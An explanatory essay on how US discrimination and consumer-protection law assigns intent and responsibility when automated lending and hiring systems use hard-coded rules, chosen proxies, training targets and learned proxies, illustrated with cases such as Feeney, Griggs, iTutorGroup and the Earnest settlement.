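# Programmed Criteria and Learned Proxies: How Law Assigns Intent and Responsibility for Automated Decisions

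## How criteria enter an automated decision, and the legal tests they meet

An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes or largely determines, such as whether a bank lends to them or whether a recruiter reads their application. The software applies criteria, which can enter it in several ways. Someone may write a criterion as a rule, select a piece of data for the system to use, or choose a setting in a menu. A criterion can also enter without anyone choosing it, when a statistical model trained on past cases gives weight to a pattern because it correlated with the outcome the model was trained to predict.

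Discrimination law restricts the criteria such decisions may use with respect to certain protected traits, including race, sex, age and disability. US law has two main theories. Disparate treatment means intentionally treating someone worse because of a protected trait. Disparate impact requires no intent and means a neutral practice that disproportionately harms a protected group without sufficient justification. Both theories developed around human decision makers who could testify about their reasons. In an automated decision, several people, often at two companies, handle different parts, and a training procedure determines others. Whether someone has a claim, and against whom, can therefore depend on where in this process the criterion entered.

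### One loan application, five points of entry

In a hypothetical case, a woman applies online to a lender for a home loan. The lender is the deployer, the company that uses an automated system to make decisions about people. It bought the system from a vendor, the company that built it.

Her application first runs through a set of hard-coded rules, conditions that a person wrote into the software and that always produce the same result when met. One of them might decline anyone who went bankrupt in the past seven years. A policy officer at the lender chose the rule and a programmer coded it. Both could know exactly what it does by reading it, but they may not know which groups it affects. To find out, they would have to count past applicants by group, unless the rule names a protected trait outright ("over 70, decline").

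If the applicant clears the rules, her details go to a model as a list of numbers. Someone on the development team chose what the list would contain, which was income, debts, years at the current address and postcode. In a segregated city, a postcode carries a good deal of information about race. It is a chosen proxy, meaning a variable that is neutral on its face but stands in for a protected trait, and that a person selected. The team could have measured how closely postcode tracked race before training the model, provided it had applicants' race on file. The team may have included postcodes because they help predict house prices, but its reason can't be found in the code because it is a fact about the people on the team.

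The model also needs a training target, the quantity it learns to predict or maximise. If the target is default, somebody has to define it, for instance as falling 90 days behind at any time in the first two years. Training on profit per loan would produce a different model from the same records, because a customer who pays late and runs up fees can be more profitable than one who pays on time. Managers usually choose the target knowingly, but they may think less about what the records leave out. A lender has repayment histories only for people it approved, so any unfairness in its old approvals shapes the sample from which the model learns.

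Then comes training. In logistic regression, one of the simplest models used for this purpose, the estimated probability of default is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ))

where each x is an input, each w is the weight on that input, and b is a constant. The training procedure starts from arbitrary weights, compares p with what happened on thousands of past loans, and shifts each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this until the error stops falling. No person chooses w₂. The team can delete race from the inputs, and the weights may still settle on some combination of address, job and spending that tracks race, because that combination lowers the error. This is a learned proxy.

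A developer can read the weights of a model with four inputs, but reading millions of weights explains very little. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, makes a related point about hiring in an opinion piece, *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026). She warns that AI systems can reject qualified people for reasons that no one, including the employer, can adequately explain. That seems right about reasons, but results are easier to examine. Anyone who has the decisions and the applicants' group membership can compare approval rates without opening the model, so a deployer may be able to find out which groups the model rejects more often without knowing why.

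If the model puts our applicant's risk of default at 6%, the cut-off determines whether the answer is yes or no. The cut-off is part of the configuration, meaning the settings that a customer or vendor fixes in a product before it runs. Configuration can include much more than a cut-off. CrimSAFE, the tenant-screening program at issue in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit's *CFHC v. CoreLogic Rental Prop. Sols* (2026), let each housing provider choose which types of offence to flag, how serious they had to be, and how far back to look, up to 99 years for convictions and seven for mere charges. The property manager in that case had set its own criteria, but it told a state commission that it did not know "the exact details as to the denial of each applicant", because it trusted the reports.

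### Purpose and awareness

When a legal claim requires intent, a lender's knowledge of what its system was doing to a group matters less than one might expect. The leading authority is *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1979.

Massachusetts ranked every veteran who passed a civil service examination above other applicants, regardless of score. Over 98% of the state's veterans were men. Helen Feeney, who was not a veteran, earned the second-highest score on a 1971 examination for a job with the Board of Dental Examiners. She ranked sixth, behind five male veterans, and a lower-scoring veteran got the job.

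Feeney relied on an old presumption that people intend the natural and foreseeable consequences of their actions. She argued that the legislature must have intended to exclude women because it knew that most veterans were men. Seven justices rejected that conclusion, though they agreed it would be disingenuous to deny that the harm to women was foreseeable. They held that discriminatory purpose means the decision maker "selected or reaffirmed" a course of action at least partly "because of" its adverse effects on a group, not merely "in spite of" them. Two justices dissented.

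The ruling leaves more room for claimants than that formula suggests. A law that classifies people by race is presumptively invalid whatever its stated purpose, and so is a neutral-looking law that is an obvious pretext for classifying by race. Effects can also be evidence of purpose. If the veterans' preference had lacked a plausible neutral explanation, its impact would have been a sign that it really classified people by sex. The preference survived because it had such an explanation and because it also disadvantaged many men who had never served.

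*Feeney* was a constitutional case against a state and included no claim under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal statute on employment discrimination. Courts have since applied its "because of" test to disparate-treatment claims under statutes, but the decision itself did not decide the law for private lenders or employers. In European law, by contrast, direct discrimination can exist without any intent.

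In the loan example, a manager at the lender reads a report showing that the model turns down Hispanic applicants more often. If she keeps the model because it predicts default well, she is aware of the effect but does not have discriminatory purpose under *Feeney*. If she keeps it because it turns them down, she does have that purpose, even though the model's weights have not changed. The word "reaffirmed" in the test matters because nobody selected the learned proxy, so nobody can have selected it for a bad reason, but the manager does decide whether to keep it after reading the report.

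### Effect and justification

Disparate impact goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power Company* (1971), which the U.S. Supreme Court decided eight years before *Feeney*. Black employees challenged the company for requiring a high school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test for jobs that only white employees had held before. Both requirements disqualified Black applicants at a substantially higher rate. The company had not meaningfully studied whether they predicted performance before adopting them; a vice president testified that it had expected them to improve the workforce in general. Employees who met neither requirement were doing the same jobs satisfactorily.

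The lower courts had found no intention to discriminate, and the company even paid two-thirds of the tuition for employees who went back to finish high school. The justices still ruled against it unanimously. They held that good intent does not save a requirement that disadvantages minority groups and is unrelated to ability to do the job, and that the employer must show that the requirement is related to the job. In the terms of the loan example, the diploma was an input that somebody chose on a hunch, and the test was a score with a cut-off.

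Courts have since turned this into three steps. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit restated them in February 2026 for the Fair Housing Act, which covers the financing of homes as well as their sale and rental:

1. The plaintiff shows that a practice caused, or predictably will cause, a discriminatory effect.
2. The defendant shows that the practice is necessary to achieve a substantial, legitimate, nondiscriminatory interest.
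3. The plaintiff shows that another practice with a less discriminatory effect could serve that interest.

For the loan, step one might be a comparison of approval rates, and step two a study showing that the score predicts default. At step three, the plaintiff's expert might retrain the model without "years at the current address" and find that it predicts nearly as well with a smaller gap in approval rates. Such a substitute is usually called a less discriminatory alternative. Finding one should be easier with software than it was for Duke Power's diploma rule, since a developer can train and compare many versions of a model. But the plaintiff first has to obtain the model and the data.

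Step one is hard to meet because the plaintiff has to prove proximate cause, a link between conduct and harm close enough for the law to hold the actor liable. The Second Circuit stressed that foreseeable harm is not enough without a direct relation between the two. Foreseeability therefore falls short under both theories, since it establishes neither purpose in the one nor causation in the other. Appeals courts also disagree about how strict the causation requirement is. The Fifth Circuit reads a 2015 Supreme Court decision, which uses the phrase "robust causality", as setting a tougher test than the federal housing regulation. The Second Circuit does not require jury instructions to use that phrase.

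The Department of Housing and Urban Development wrote the three steps into that regulation in 2013, but HUD (2026) proposed in January to delete them and leave the matter to the courts. Deletion would not by itself end disparate-impact claims, because the same 2015 decision recognised them under the Fair Housing Act. The Second Circuit applied the three steps five weeks after the proposal.

### The four-fifths rule

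How large must a disparity be before it counts? For hiring and promotion there is a rule of thumb, in guidelines from the EEOC (1978). It compares each racial, ethnic or sex group with whichever group has the highest selection rate:

impact ratio = (selected from group A ÷ applicants from group A) ÷ (selected from group B ÷ applicants from group B)

Here B is the group with the highest rate. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8, or four-fifths, as evidence of adverse impact.

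The rule doesn't govern lending, but the same calculation can be applied to loan approvals, and it shows how much the cut-off matters. Suppose the invented lender's model scores 1,000 white and 400 Hispanic applicants. With a cut-off at an 8% risk of default, the lender approves 800 of the white applicants (80%) and 272 of the Hispanic applicants (68%), a ratio of 0.85. The lender then tightens the cut-off to 5%, without changing the model, its inputs or its training target. It now approves 600 white applicants (60%) and 160 Hispanic applicants (40%), and the ratio drops to 0.67.

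The ratio can also hide large differences in rejection rates. If the lender approved 98% of one group and 92% of the other, it would pass easily at 0.94, yet the second group's rejection rate would be four times the first's. Under the guidelines, smaller differences can still count as adverse impact when they are significant in both statistical and practical terms, and larger ones may not when they are based on very few people.

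Under the guidelines, if the selection process as a whole shows an adverse impact, the employer should examine each component; if it doesn't, the agencies usually won't scrutinize the components. In software built from several components, a harsh hard-coded rule could therefore go unnoticed if a model happens to offset its effect. The guidelines also recognize a difference between uses of the same test. Evidence that justifies it as a pass/fail screen may be too weak to justify ranking people by their scores, so a company has to defend how it uses the scores separately from the scores themselves.

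The guidelines were never fully binding law. The EEOC (2026) describes its power to issue legislative rules under Title VII as limited to procedure, record-keeping and reporting. The agency now intends to withdraw the guidelines. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review, and according to the National Law Review, the agency's agenda projected final action in November 2026 and effect from January 2027. Other agencies could keep applying the guidelines. The Labor Department's version was still in the federal code on 16 June 2026 (eCFR, *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, 1978).

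### Consumer protection, and the routes set against the tests

Consumer-protection law also applies to this software. It covers business practices that mislead people or cause them unjustified harm, and a claim doesn't have to involve a protected trait. If the lender advertises that a loan officer reviews every application, but the software rejects people without human review, the statement is misleading regardless of which groups are rejected. The intent behind the practice usually doesn't matter.

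The table gives the main question that each route raises under each test.

| Route and usual decision maker | Disparate treatment | Disparate impact | Consumer protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-coded rule: policy staff, programmer | Does it name a trait? If not, why did they write it? | Does it exclude one group more, and is it necessary? | Did the company misdescribe the rule? |
| Chosen proxy: development team | Did they pick the variable because of its link to the trait? | Would the model work nearly as well without it? | Did the company deny using such data? |
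| Training target: managers, development team | Did they define it to disadvantage a group? | Would another target serve the same need with a smaller gap? | Does the target reward harm to customers? |
| Learned proxy: no one; others may keep it | Did anyone keep it because of its effect? | Does use of the model cause the gap? | Did anyone promise an unbiased model? |
| Configuration: deployer or vendor | Why this setting? | Would another setting do? Whose act caused the harm? | Did the vendor describe the settings accurately? |

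## Rules and variables that people choose

The clearest US case about a hard-coded rule on a protected trait involved iTutorGroup, three linked companies that sold online English lessons to students in China and hired thousands of tutors in the United States each year. The EEOC (2022) sued them under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, which protects workers aged 40 and over. It alleged that in 2020 they programmed their application software to reject women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older, and that this led to the rejection of more than 200 qualified applicants. One of them, a woman over 55, applied again with a later birth date and got an interview, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. iTutorGroup, Inc*.

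The alleged rule would fit on one line of code:

reject if (female and age ≥ 55) or (male and age ≥ 60)

Because such a rule is fixed, the woman's second application worked as a controlled experiment. If she changed only her birth date, that change must explain the interview. The rule also depends on sex, since it rejects a 57-year-old woman but not a man of the same age, yet the EEOC sued only over age.

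The companies denied the allegations and argued that tutors were independent contractors, whom the age statute doesn't cover. The two sides planned to investigate that question before turning to the rejected applicants, but they settled first, so no court ruled on the software. In the consent decree in *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. iTutorGroup, Inc.* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York, 2023), the companies agreed to pay $365,000, or roughly $1,800 for each rejected applicant, and admitted nothing. They had already stopped recruiting tutors in the United States. If they start again, they may not screen applicants by age or sex, and they may not ask for a birth date before offering a job, though they can ask whether the applicant is over 18.

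Law360 headlined its report on the settlement "EEOC Deal In AI Suit May Be Tip Of Enforcement Iceberg", and the Clearinghouse also describes the software as AI-aided. The EEOC had encouraged this reading when it announced the suit and Burrows, then its chair, called the case an example of why the agency had launched an initiative on AI and algorithmic fairness. But the law firm Seyfarth, in *EEOC's Settlement Challenging Simple Algorithm Provides Warning for Employers Using Artificial Intelligence* (2023), pointed out that the complaint alleged only that the system asked for dates of birth and rejected people by age, which requires no AI. The EEOC (2023) did not mention AI when it announced the settlement. The case is a very weak precedent for machine learning because anyone could have applied the same filter with a spreadsheet.

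Seyfarth also describes a larger group of settlements over equally simple technology. In 2022 and 2023, the Justice Department settled with 30 employers, for more than $1.6 million in total, over their use of the Georgia Institute of Technology's college recruiting platform. Employers could advertise internships there as open to US citizens only, and in many cases the platform then blocked other students from applying. The employers didn't write any software, but the department held them responsible for restricting who could apply on someone else's platform.

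### Explicit rules and good motives

Sound evidence that tutors over 60 quit sooner would almost certainly not have helped iTutorGroup, because a rule that explicitly uses a protected trait is disparate treatment even when the employer has a sensible or kind reason for it.

*Los Angeles Department of Water & Power v. Manhart* (1978) involved accurate statistics. The department had about 2,000 female and 10,000 male employees. Using mortality tables and its own experience, it calculated that the women would live a few years longer on average. The same monthly pension would then cost more for the average woman, so the department required women to pay more into the pension fund, about 15% more according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Women's greater longevity raises equality issue*.

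The U.S. Supreme Court found a violation of Title VII even though the averages were accurate and the case did not depend on any hostility towards women. The statute protects individuals, and many women die younger than the average man. Each of them had paid extra to cover years she would not live. In the terms of the loan example, the department had included sex as an input because it improved the prediction. Predictive value is central to defending a practice against a disparate-impact claim, but it does not excuse an employer that sorts people by sex.

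Five years later, the U.S. Supreme Court (1983) extended *Manhart* to a retirement plan for Arizona state employees. The sex-based tables belonged to outside insurers, but the Court held the state liable because it had chosen those insurers.

*International Union, UAW v. Johnson Controls* (1991) concerned a policy meant to protect unborn children. The company made batteries, which exposed workers to lead, and lead can harm a foetus. After several employees with high levels of lead in their blood became pregnant, the company barred women from the exposed jobs unless they had medical proof that they could not have children. It placed no such limit on men, although there was evidence that lead harms male fertility too. The justices held that the policy was explicit sex discrimination and that its protective aim did not make it neutral. The company's only remaining defence was to show that sex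 was a genuine qualification for the job. It couldn't do so, because fertile women made batteries as well as anyone else.

These cases are consistent with *Feeney*. The Massachusetts rule referred to veterans, so Helen Feeney needed other evidence that the legislature wanted to exclude women. When a rule refers to sex, the employer has chosen that rule because of sex, whatever the employer hoped to achieve. A plaintiff who can get the line of code, or show its effect as the tutor did, doesn't have to find out what the programmer was thinking.

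### Correlation with a trait

A company that deletes a birth-date rule could still reject everyone with more than 25 years' experience. Experience is a chosen proxy for age, and courts have two lines of authority on whether using it amounts to using age itself.

In *Hazen Paper Co. v. Biggins* (1993), a paper company had fired a 62-year-old man a few weeks before he would have completed the ten years' service that secured his pension. The Supreme Court held that age and years of service are "analytically distinct", although they usually go together. A 35-year-old who has worked somewhere for ten years has more service than a 60-year-old who joined last month. Firing someone to save on his pension may well break pension law, but it is not, for that reason alone, age discrimination.

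The Court noted, however, that pension status could serve as a proxy for age in a disparate-treatment claim if an employer targeted people with a particular status because it assumed they were old. Using the same variable can therefore be lawful under the age statute at one company and unlawful at another, depending on why each company chose it.

In *Kentucky Retirement Systems v. EEOC* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court extended this reasoning to a pension formula that explicitly used age. Kentucky let workers in hazardous jobs retire after 20 years' service, or at 55 with at least five. If a worker became disabled before qualifying, the state added the missing years when it calculated the pension. A worker who became disabled after 55 had no missing years to add and could receive less than a younger disabled worker. The Court held, five to four, that this difference was not disparate treatment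 without proof that age, rather than pension status, had "actually motivated" it. The majority described pensions as a special case and kept the ordinary rule that an explicit age classification is enough to show disparate treatment.

The other line of cases concerns proxies so close to a trait that courts may treat them as the trait. In the Seventh Circuit case *McWright v. Alexander* (1992), Debra McWright, who worked in the Department of Education's civil rights office, asked for leave to care for a child she was adopting. Polio in infancy had left her unable to bear children. Her managers wanted exact dates in advance, which someone waiting for an adoption placement can't give. They also told her to finish her pending cases first, then gave her three more the next day. According to her complaint, they routinely granted leave to biological mothers.

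The trial judge dismissed the claim because a notice requirement would affect any adoptive parent, disabled or not. The appeals court reversed, holding that an employer may not use a technically neutral classification as a proxy to evade the ban on intentional discrimination. The court gave the example of gray hair, which a few young people have but which is so closely associated with age that rejecting gray-haired applicants would amount to rejecting older ones. The judges called this use of a proxy "constructive" disparate treatment.

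The ruling was modest. It let McWright continue her case, and the judges described their own theory about a bias towards biological mothers as speculation. They also allowed her to argue disparate impact and thought the facts might support an ordinary claim of intentional discrimination.

### A lease requirement in Newport Beach

The Ninth Circuit gave a fuller definition of proxy discrimination in *Pac. Shores Properties v. City of Newport Beach*, a 2013 decision about zoning in California. Many of the city's residents objected to group homes for people recovering from addiction, whom federal housing law protects as disabled. In 2008 the council changed its definition of a "single housekeeping unit", the kind of household that could live in any residential area, to require that members share a written lease and choose their own housemates. In most group homes the residents sign no lease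 and the staff decide who moves in. The new criteria did not mention disability, but they removed almost all of the group homes from the category.

Much evidence indicated why the council chose them. One council member told the public that officials had considered banning unlicensed homes from most areas but expected a court to block a ban immediately. He asked residents to judge the council by its results. By the city's own figures, the ordinance cut the number of beds in group homes by 40%. It left 33 of the city's 16,811 residential parcels as possible sites for a new home.

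The trial judge nevertheless treated the evidence of intent as irrelevant, because the group homes could not point to a comparable household that the city had treated better. The ordinance was even stricter on boarding houses and fraternities. The appeals court disagreed, reasoning that under this test a defendant could admit its purpose and still escape liability by harming enough other people along with its target. The court called this practice "overdiscrimination" and said in a footnote that it differs in degree from proxy discrimination. A defendant commits proxy discrimination, which the court regards as a form of explicit classification, when it uses criteria that are "almost exclusively indicators of membership in the disfavored group".

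The court sent the case back for trial because the group homes had enough evidence of the council's purpose, so the footnote did not decide the appeal. Even that ruling was controversial, and in *Pac. Shores Properties v. City of Newport Beach* (2014), five Ninth Circuit judges dissented from the refusal to rehear the case and called the panel's theory of liability "entirely unprecedented".

### How courts judge a stand-in

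Both lines of authority direct attention to how closely the variable fits the trait and why someone picked it.

Fit can be measured, though neither *McWright* nor *Pac. Shores* gives a threshold. Suppose a tutoring company had 1,000 applicants in 2020, 200 of them 55 or older. If it rejected everyone who left school in 1983 or earlier, it might turn away 190 of the older applicants and 10 of the younger ones. Since 95% of the people it rejected would be 55 or older, the school-leaving year would be an "almost exclusive" indicator of age. If it instead rejected everyone with more than 25 years' teaching experience, it might turn away 60 older applicants and 40 younger ones, so the share would be only 60%. Experience would still be correlated with age, but it would more closely resemble the years of service in *Hazen Paper*.

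These figures describe the people whom a criterion excludes. The share of the protected group that it excludes can be quite different. Gray hair is a good indicator that someone is older, but a rule against it would miss every older applicant who is bald or uses dye. The Ninth Circuit's wording suggests that the first kind of figure matters more, which seems sensible because an employer shouldn't escape liability just because it excluded only some of the people it wanted to exclude.

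To find the reason for a choice, *Pac. Shores* used factors from a 1977 Supreme Court case: statistics that only discrimination can explain, the history behind the decision, the sequence of events, departures from normal procedure, and the legislative or administrative record. For a variable in a model, the equivalents would be design documents, messages among developers, or an unexplained exception to the usual approval process. In the Ninth Circuit, any indication of a discriminatory motive may be enough for a plaintiff to reach trial.

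Neither line of cases settles what happens when the fit is very close and the reason is innocent. Suppose the tutoring company rejected people who left school before 1984 because the schools had adopted a better English syllabus that year. Under the *Pac. Shores* footnote, the fit alone could make this an age rule. Under *Hazen Paper*, the rule would concern syllabuses rather than age, and it is hard to see how a lower court could ignore that decision. Perhaps the best way to reconcile them is to treat a near-perfect fit as strong evidence that the innocent reason is not the real one. The company would then have to explain why it didn't test applicants' English instead.

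The distinction between disparate treatment and disparate impact can determine whether a job applicant has a claim at all. The Supreme Court decided in 2005 that the Age Discrimination in Employment Act allows disparate-impact claims, but the Seventh and Eleventh Circuits have since held that outside job applicants cannot bring them. In those circuits, an outside applicant rejected over a proxy for age has to prove disparate treatment or rely on another law.

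### The Earnest settlement

In July 2025 Massachusetts settled with Earnest Operations, a company that makes and refinances student loans. The state's allegations covered a hard-coded rule, a chosen proxy, and a later model built to imitate earlier decisions. Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million but denied the allegations and denied breaking any law. The agreement, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *In the matter of Earnest Operations LLC*, is an assurance of discontinuance, which ends an investigation without a lawsuit, so no court tested the evidence.

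According to the state, an application went through up to three automated stages: a prescreen, a "quick decline" and a risk score. The first two included "knockout rules", thresholds an applicant had to meet to be eligible. The score produced a recommendation on whether to lend and at what interest rate. Until 2018, human underwriters could in practice override the recommendation, and there was no written policy on when to do so. An underwriter might offer better terms to someone who worked at a top law firm, and some applicants with similar finances got different results.

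Until June 2023, one of Earnest's knockout rules automatically denied anyone who did not have at least a green card, which is proof of permanent residence. The rule applied at the prescreen, before the person had submitted a full application and before Earnest had assessed their ability to repay. The state alleged that the rule "created a risk of a disparate outcome" on the basis of national origin, in violation of the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and that it was unfair and deceptive under the state's consumer-protection statute. The state did not call the rule intentional discrimination, even though it was as rigid as iTutorGroup's alleged rule.

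The wording probably reflects the fact that the credit statute lists national origin as a protected trait but does not list immigration status. The Supreme Court drew a similar distinction for employment in *Espinoza v. Farah Manufacturing* (1973). It held that refusing to hire non-citizens is not in itself national-origin discrimination, although it can be when it has that purpose or effect. A hard-coded rule can thus rest on a proxy, and the certainty with which software applies it does not turn the proxy into the trait. (A 2026 federal credit rule has since addressed proxies directly.)

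The chosen proxy was the cohort default rate, the U.S. Department of Education's figure for the average rate at which a college's former students default on their loans. Earnest used it in refinancing until September 2017, in what the agreement calls a "scorecard model". People selected the scorecard's variables, on the hypothesis that these would predict default, and set the weights themselves rather than using a training procedure. Each applicant's total score included a subscore for their college's default rate.

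A nurse could get a lower score and a higher interest rate than another nurse with the same income, debts and payment history because many former students of her college had defaulted. The state alleged that Black and Hispanic applicants were more likely than white applicants to be penalised in this way, although the agreement gives no figures for the gap. It did not allege that anyone at Earnest picked the variable because of race, so this is a disparate-impact allegation, and under the approach in *Hazen Paper* it would be hard to turn it into a disparate-treatment one. The state did allege that Earnest "knew or should have known" that the practice was unfair or deceptive, which is much easier to prove than purpose.

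Applicants had little chance of discovering the variable. When a lender refuses credit, federal law requires it to give specific reasons. Employees who declined an applicant manually picked the reasons from a drop-down menu, and some versions of the menu did not include all the educational variables in the scoring models. The state said that if the true reason was missing, the employee chose another one.

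Earnest launched a separate product for new student loans in 2019. The state alleged that Earnest designed that product's model, at least in part, to replicate its earlier refinancing decisions. A model trained to replicate past decisions scores better when it copies the criteria behind them, even if a criterion doesn't help predict default. It could match 99% of those decisions and still predict repayment poorly. Training the model to predict default instead could show that an old criterion was useless, within the limits of the data.

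The state also alleged that Earnest never tested its models for disparate impact or tested the effect of particular inputs. Company policy required someone to certify to the compliance officer that any new underwriting criterion met its fair-lending policy, but the state alleged that the officer never received a written certification. Because people had selected the criteria, the missing checks would not have been technically difficult. Earnest could have compared results with and without the default-rate subscore, using estimates of race if it had no records.

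As with iTutorGroup, the publicity emphasised AI. *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2025) attributed the unlawful practices partly to the company's "AI use". The agreement defines an "Artificial Intelligence Model" as any algorithmic program or tool that Earnest used for automated underwriting decisions, which covers both machine learning and a scorecard whose weights people chose by hand. A broad definition makes sense for an enforcement agency, which doesn't want a company to escape its obligations by switching to simpler software. But one can't tell from the label how a criterion got into the system.

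### Remedies for rules and for models

The obligations in the agreement are more discriminating than its definition. Earnest has to maintain separate policies for knockout rules and scoring models.

| | Knockout rules | Scoring models |
|---|---|---|
| What the company must list | Features, thresholds, dates of use, test results | Training algorithms, training and test data, parameters, dates of use, test results |
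| Fair-lending tests | Every year and after trigger events | Every year and after trigger events, such as a new or updated model |
| Data to keep | Data related to the rules | Each applicant's inputs, the prediction and how the company used it, the decision, any price offered, and repayment history for loans made |
| How to correct problems | Assess and monitor the rules | Monitor, retrain or otherwise modify the models |
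| Specific bans | No automatic denial for lacking a green card | No cohort default rate or school rank as an input; no replication of the green-card rule |

For models, the state also wants records of the predictions and outcomes for individual applicants, because a model's parameters may explain little, whereas features and thresholds describe a rule completely. Earnest must also have methods to ensure that it uses interpretable models for credit decisions, and it must be able to check the accuracy of every reason it gives a rejected applicant.

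The bans also require different kinds of work. Earnest can comply with two of them by deleting the green-card rule and removing the default-rate column from its data. iTutorGroup's promise not to ask for birth dates similarly keeps age out of its rules, because a rule cannot use an age that the company never collects. But Earnest also promised that its models would not replicate the green-card rule, and it can't fulfil that promise by deleting anything. A model trained on the company's past decisions might reproduce the refusals through a learned proxy, such as a short US credit history. To check, Earnest would have to run applicants without green cards through the model and see how many it approves.

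## Correlations that a model learns

Earnest promised that its models would not replicate the green-card rule. That promise makes sense only if a model can recover a criterion its developers deleted. Models can do this, and an example with a single input shows how.

A lender has records of 2,000 past borrowers, 1,000 each from group A and group B, who live in two postcodes. In both postcodes, 10% of group A's borrowers and 20% of group B's defaulted, so postcode does not predict default within either group. But only 20% of group A lives in postcode 1, compared with 80% of group B.

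The lender deletes the group column and trains a model on postcode alone. Postcode 1 has 200 borrowers from A, with 20 defaults, and 800 from B, with 160, so its overall rate is 18%. In postcode 2, 800 borrowers from A had 80 defaults and 200 from B had 40, which makes 12%. If training starts by predicting 15% for everyone, the prediction is three points too low in postcode 1 and three too high in postcode 2. The procedure shifts the weight on postcode until those errors are gone, and arrives at

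estimated risk = 0.12 + 0.06 × x

where x is 1 for people in postcode 1 and 0 for everyone else. With a cut-off at 15%, the lender approves everyone in postcode 2 and nobody in postcode 1. That means 80% of A and 20% of B, an impact ratio of 0.25.

Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. When a model lacks a variable that matters, the variables it does have absorb part of the missing one's effect:

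weight without group data = weight with group data + (effect of group × difference in group share)

With group data, the model would give postcode a weight of zero. The effect of belonging to B is 0.10, the gap between the two groups' default rates. B makes up 80% of postcode 1 and 20% of postcode 2, a difference of 0.6. Without group data, the weight on postcode is therefore 0 + 0.10 × 0.6 = 0.06, which is the difference between the postcodes' default rates of 18% and 12%.

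Deleting the trait narrowed the gap in approvals, but most of it remains. A model given each person's group would have approved all of A and none of B. The model without it rejects 200 people from A, whose risk is only 10%, because of who their neighbours are, and approves 200 people from B, whose risk is 20%. More data would widen the gap again. If job histories and shopping records let a model infer group correctly for 95% of people, the same cut-off would approve 95% of A and 5% of B.

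### Stand-ins and true predictors

A gap like this can come from a true predictor that is unevenly distributed between groups, a stand-in for the trait, or a training target that measures the wrong thing. In the example, postcode is purely a stand-in. Suppose that the lender had used heavy debt instead, that 20% of A and 80% of B were heavily indebted, and that debt affected risk equally in both groups.

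| | Postcode as input | Heavy debt as input |
|---|---|---|
| Default rate in A, with and without the flag | 10% and 10% | 18% and 12% |
| Default rate in B, with and without the flag | 20% and 20% | 18% and 12% |
| Default rate overall, with and without the flag | 18% and 12% | 18% and 12% |
| Approved at a 15% cut-off | 80% of A, 20% of B | 80% of A, 20% of B |

Here "the flag" means living in postcode 1 or having heavy debts. The two models have the same weight, accuracy and impact ratio, and differ only in the rates within each group. The lender learns something about an individual borrower from debt, whereas postcode only helps it guess which group the borrower belongs to.

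The law professors Prince and Schwarcz (2020) build their definition of proxy discrimination on this difference in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*. They count a practice with a disparate impact as proxy discrimination only if its usefulness to the firm comes at least partly from that impact. They imagine a life insurer whose model charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans' access to genetic testing for cancer risk. Membership stands in for genetic risk, and it would probably stop predicting claims in a model that controlled for genes. It probably does not stand in for race, even though the higher prices fall mainly on Black customers, because it would predict claims just as well after controlling for race.

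Whether better data would help depends on why the trait predicts the outcome. The gene for Huntington's disease causes the disease, so a model without genetic data will keep using information that correlates with the gene, such as visits to a support group's website. Sex predicts car-insurance claims partly because girls tend to drive more carefully than boys, and care is hard to measure. Once insurers can record how often a driver brakes suddenly, proxies for sex become less useful. If a job requires height and the employer hasn't recorded applicants' heights, a model might rely on viewing habits that correlate with sex. Asking applicants how tall they are could solve the problem.

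Prince and Schwarcz conclude that unintentional proxy discrimination by AI is "virtually inevitable" when the law forbids using a predictive trait and no permitted data captures its predictive power more directly. Race may not meet this condition in lending. It doesn't cause default the way a gene causes Huntington's, so fuller information about savings or family support might make a lender's proxies for race less useful. Their argument is most convincing for genetic and health information, where the trait itself often causes the cost being predicted.

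Even a variable that truly predicts an outcome can be a proxy for a protected trait. *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, which Barocas and Selbst (2015) prepared for the EEOC, describes Evolv, a company that sold employers a tool for predicting which workers would quit. One of the best predictors was the distance between home and work. That is probably a true predictor, since long commutes are tiring, but in segregated cities it also correlates with race. Evolv dropped it, while other companies kept using it. Barocas and Selbst see no obvious way to decide how strongly a variable must correlate with a protected trait to be worrying, or how relevant it must be to justify its use anyway.

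### The wrong target, and biased examples

A well-known case of a bad training target comes from health care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial program that US health systems used to choose patients for extra help. By industry estimates at the time, such tools covered roughly 200 million people in the country each year. The program predicted how much a patient's care would cost, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. But health systems spent less on Black patients than on white patients because Black patients had less access to care. Black patients were therefore considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. Correcting the disparity would have raised the proportion of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

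The program didn't need a stand-in for race to produce this result. Even a perfect forecast of costs would have produced it, so adding inputs or checking the forecasts' accuracy would not have helped. Because someone chose cost as the target, in law this looks more like a decision that a person has to defend than a correlation that emerged in training.

*Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) reports that an Amazon team began building the tool in 2014. The team created 500 models for particular jobs and locations and trained them to recognise about 50,000 terms from ten years of past applicants' résumés, which came mostly from men. By 2015 the company had realised that the models penalised the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and marked down graduates of two women's colleges. The models also favoured verbs that were more common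 on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

Amazon edited the models to treat the offending terms as neutral, but the models could still have sorted candidates unfairly in other ways. They also recommended unqualified people almost at random. Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017. Dastin's account relies on five anonymous people who knew the project. Amazon said that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but it did not dispute that they had looked at the recommendations.

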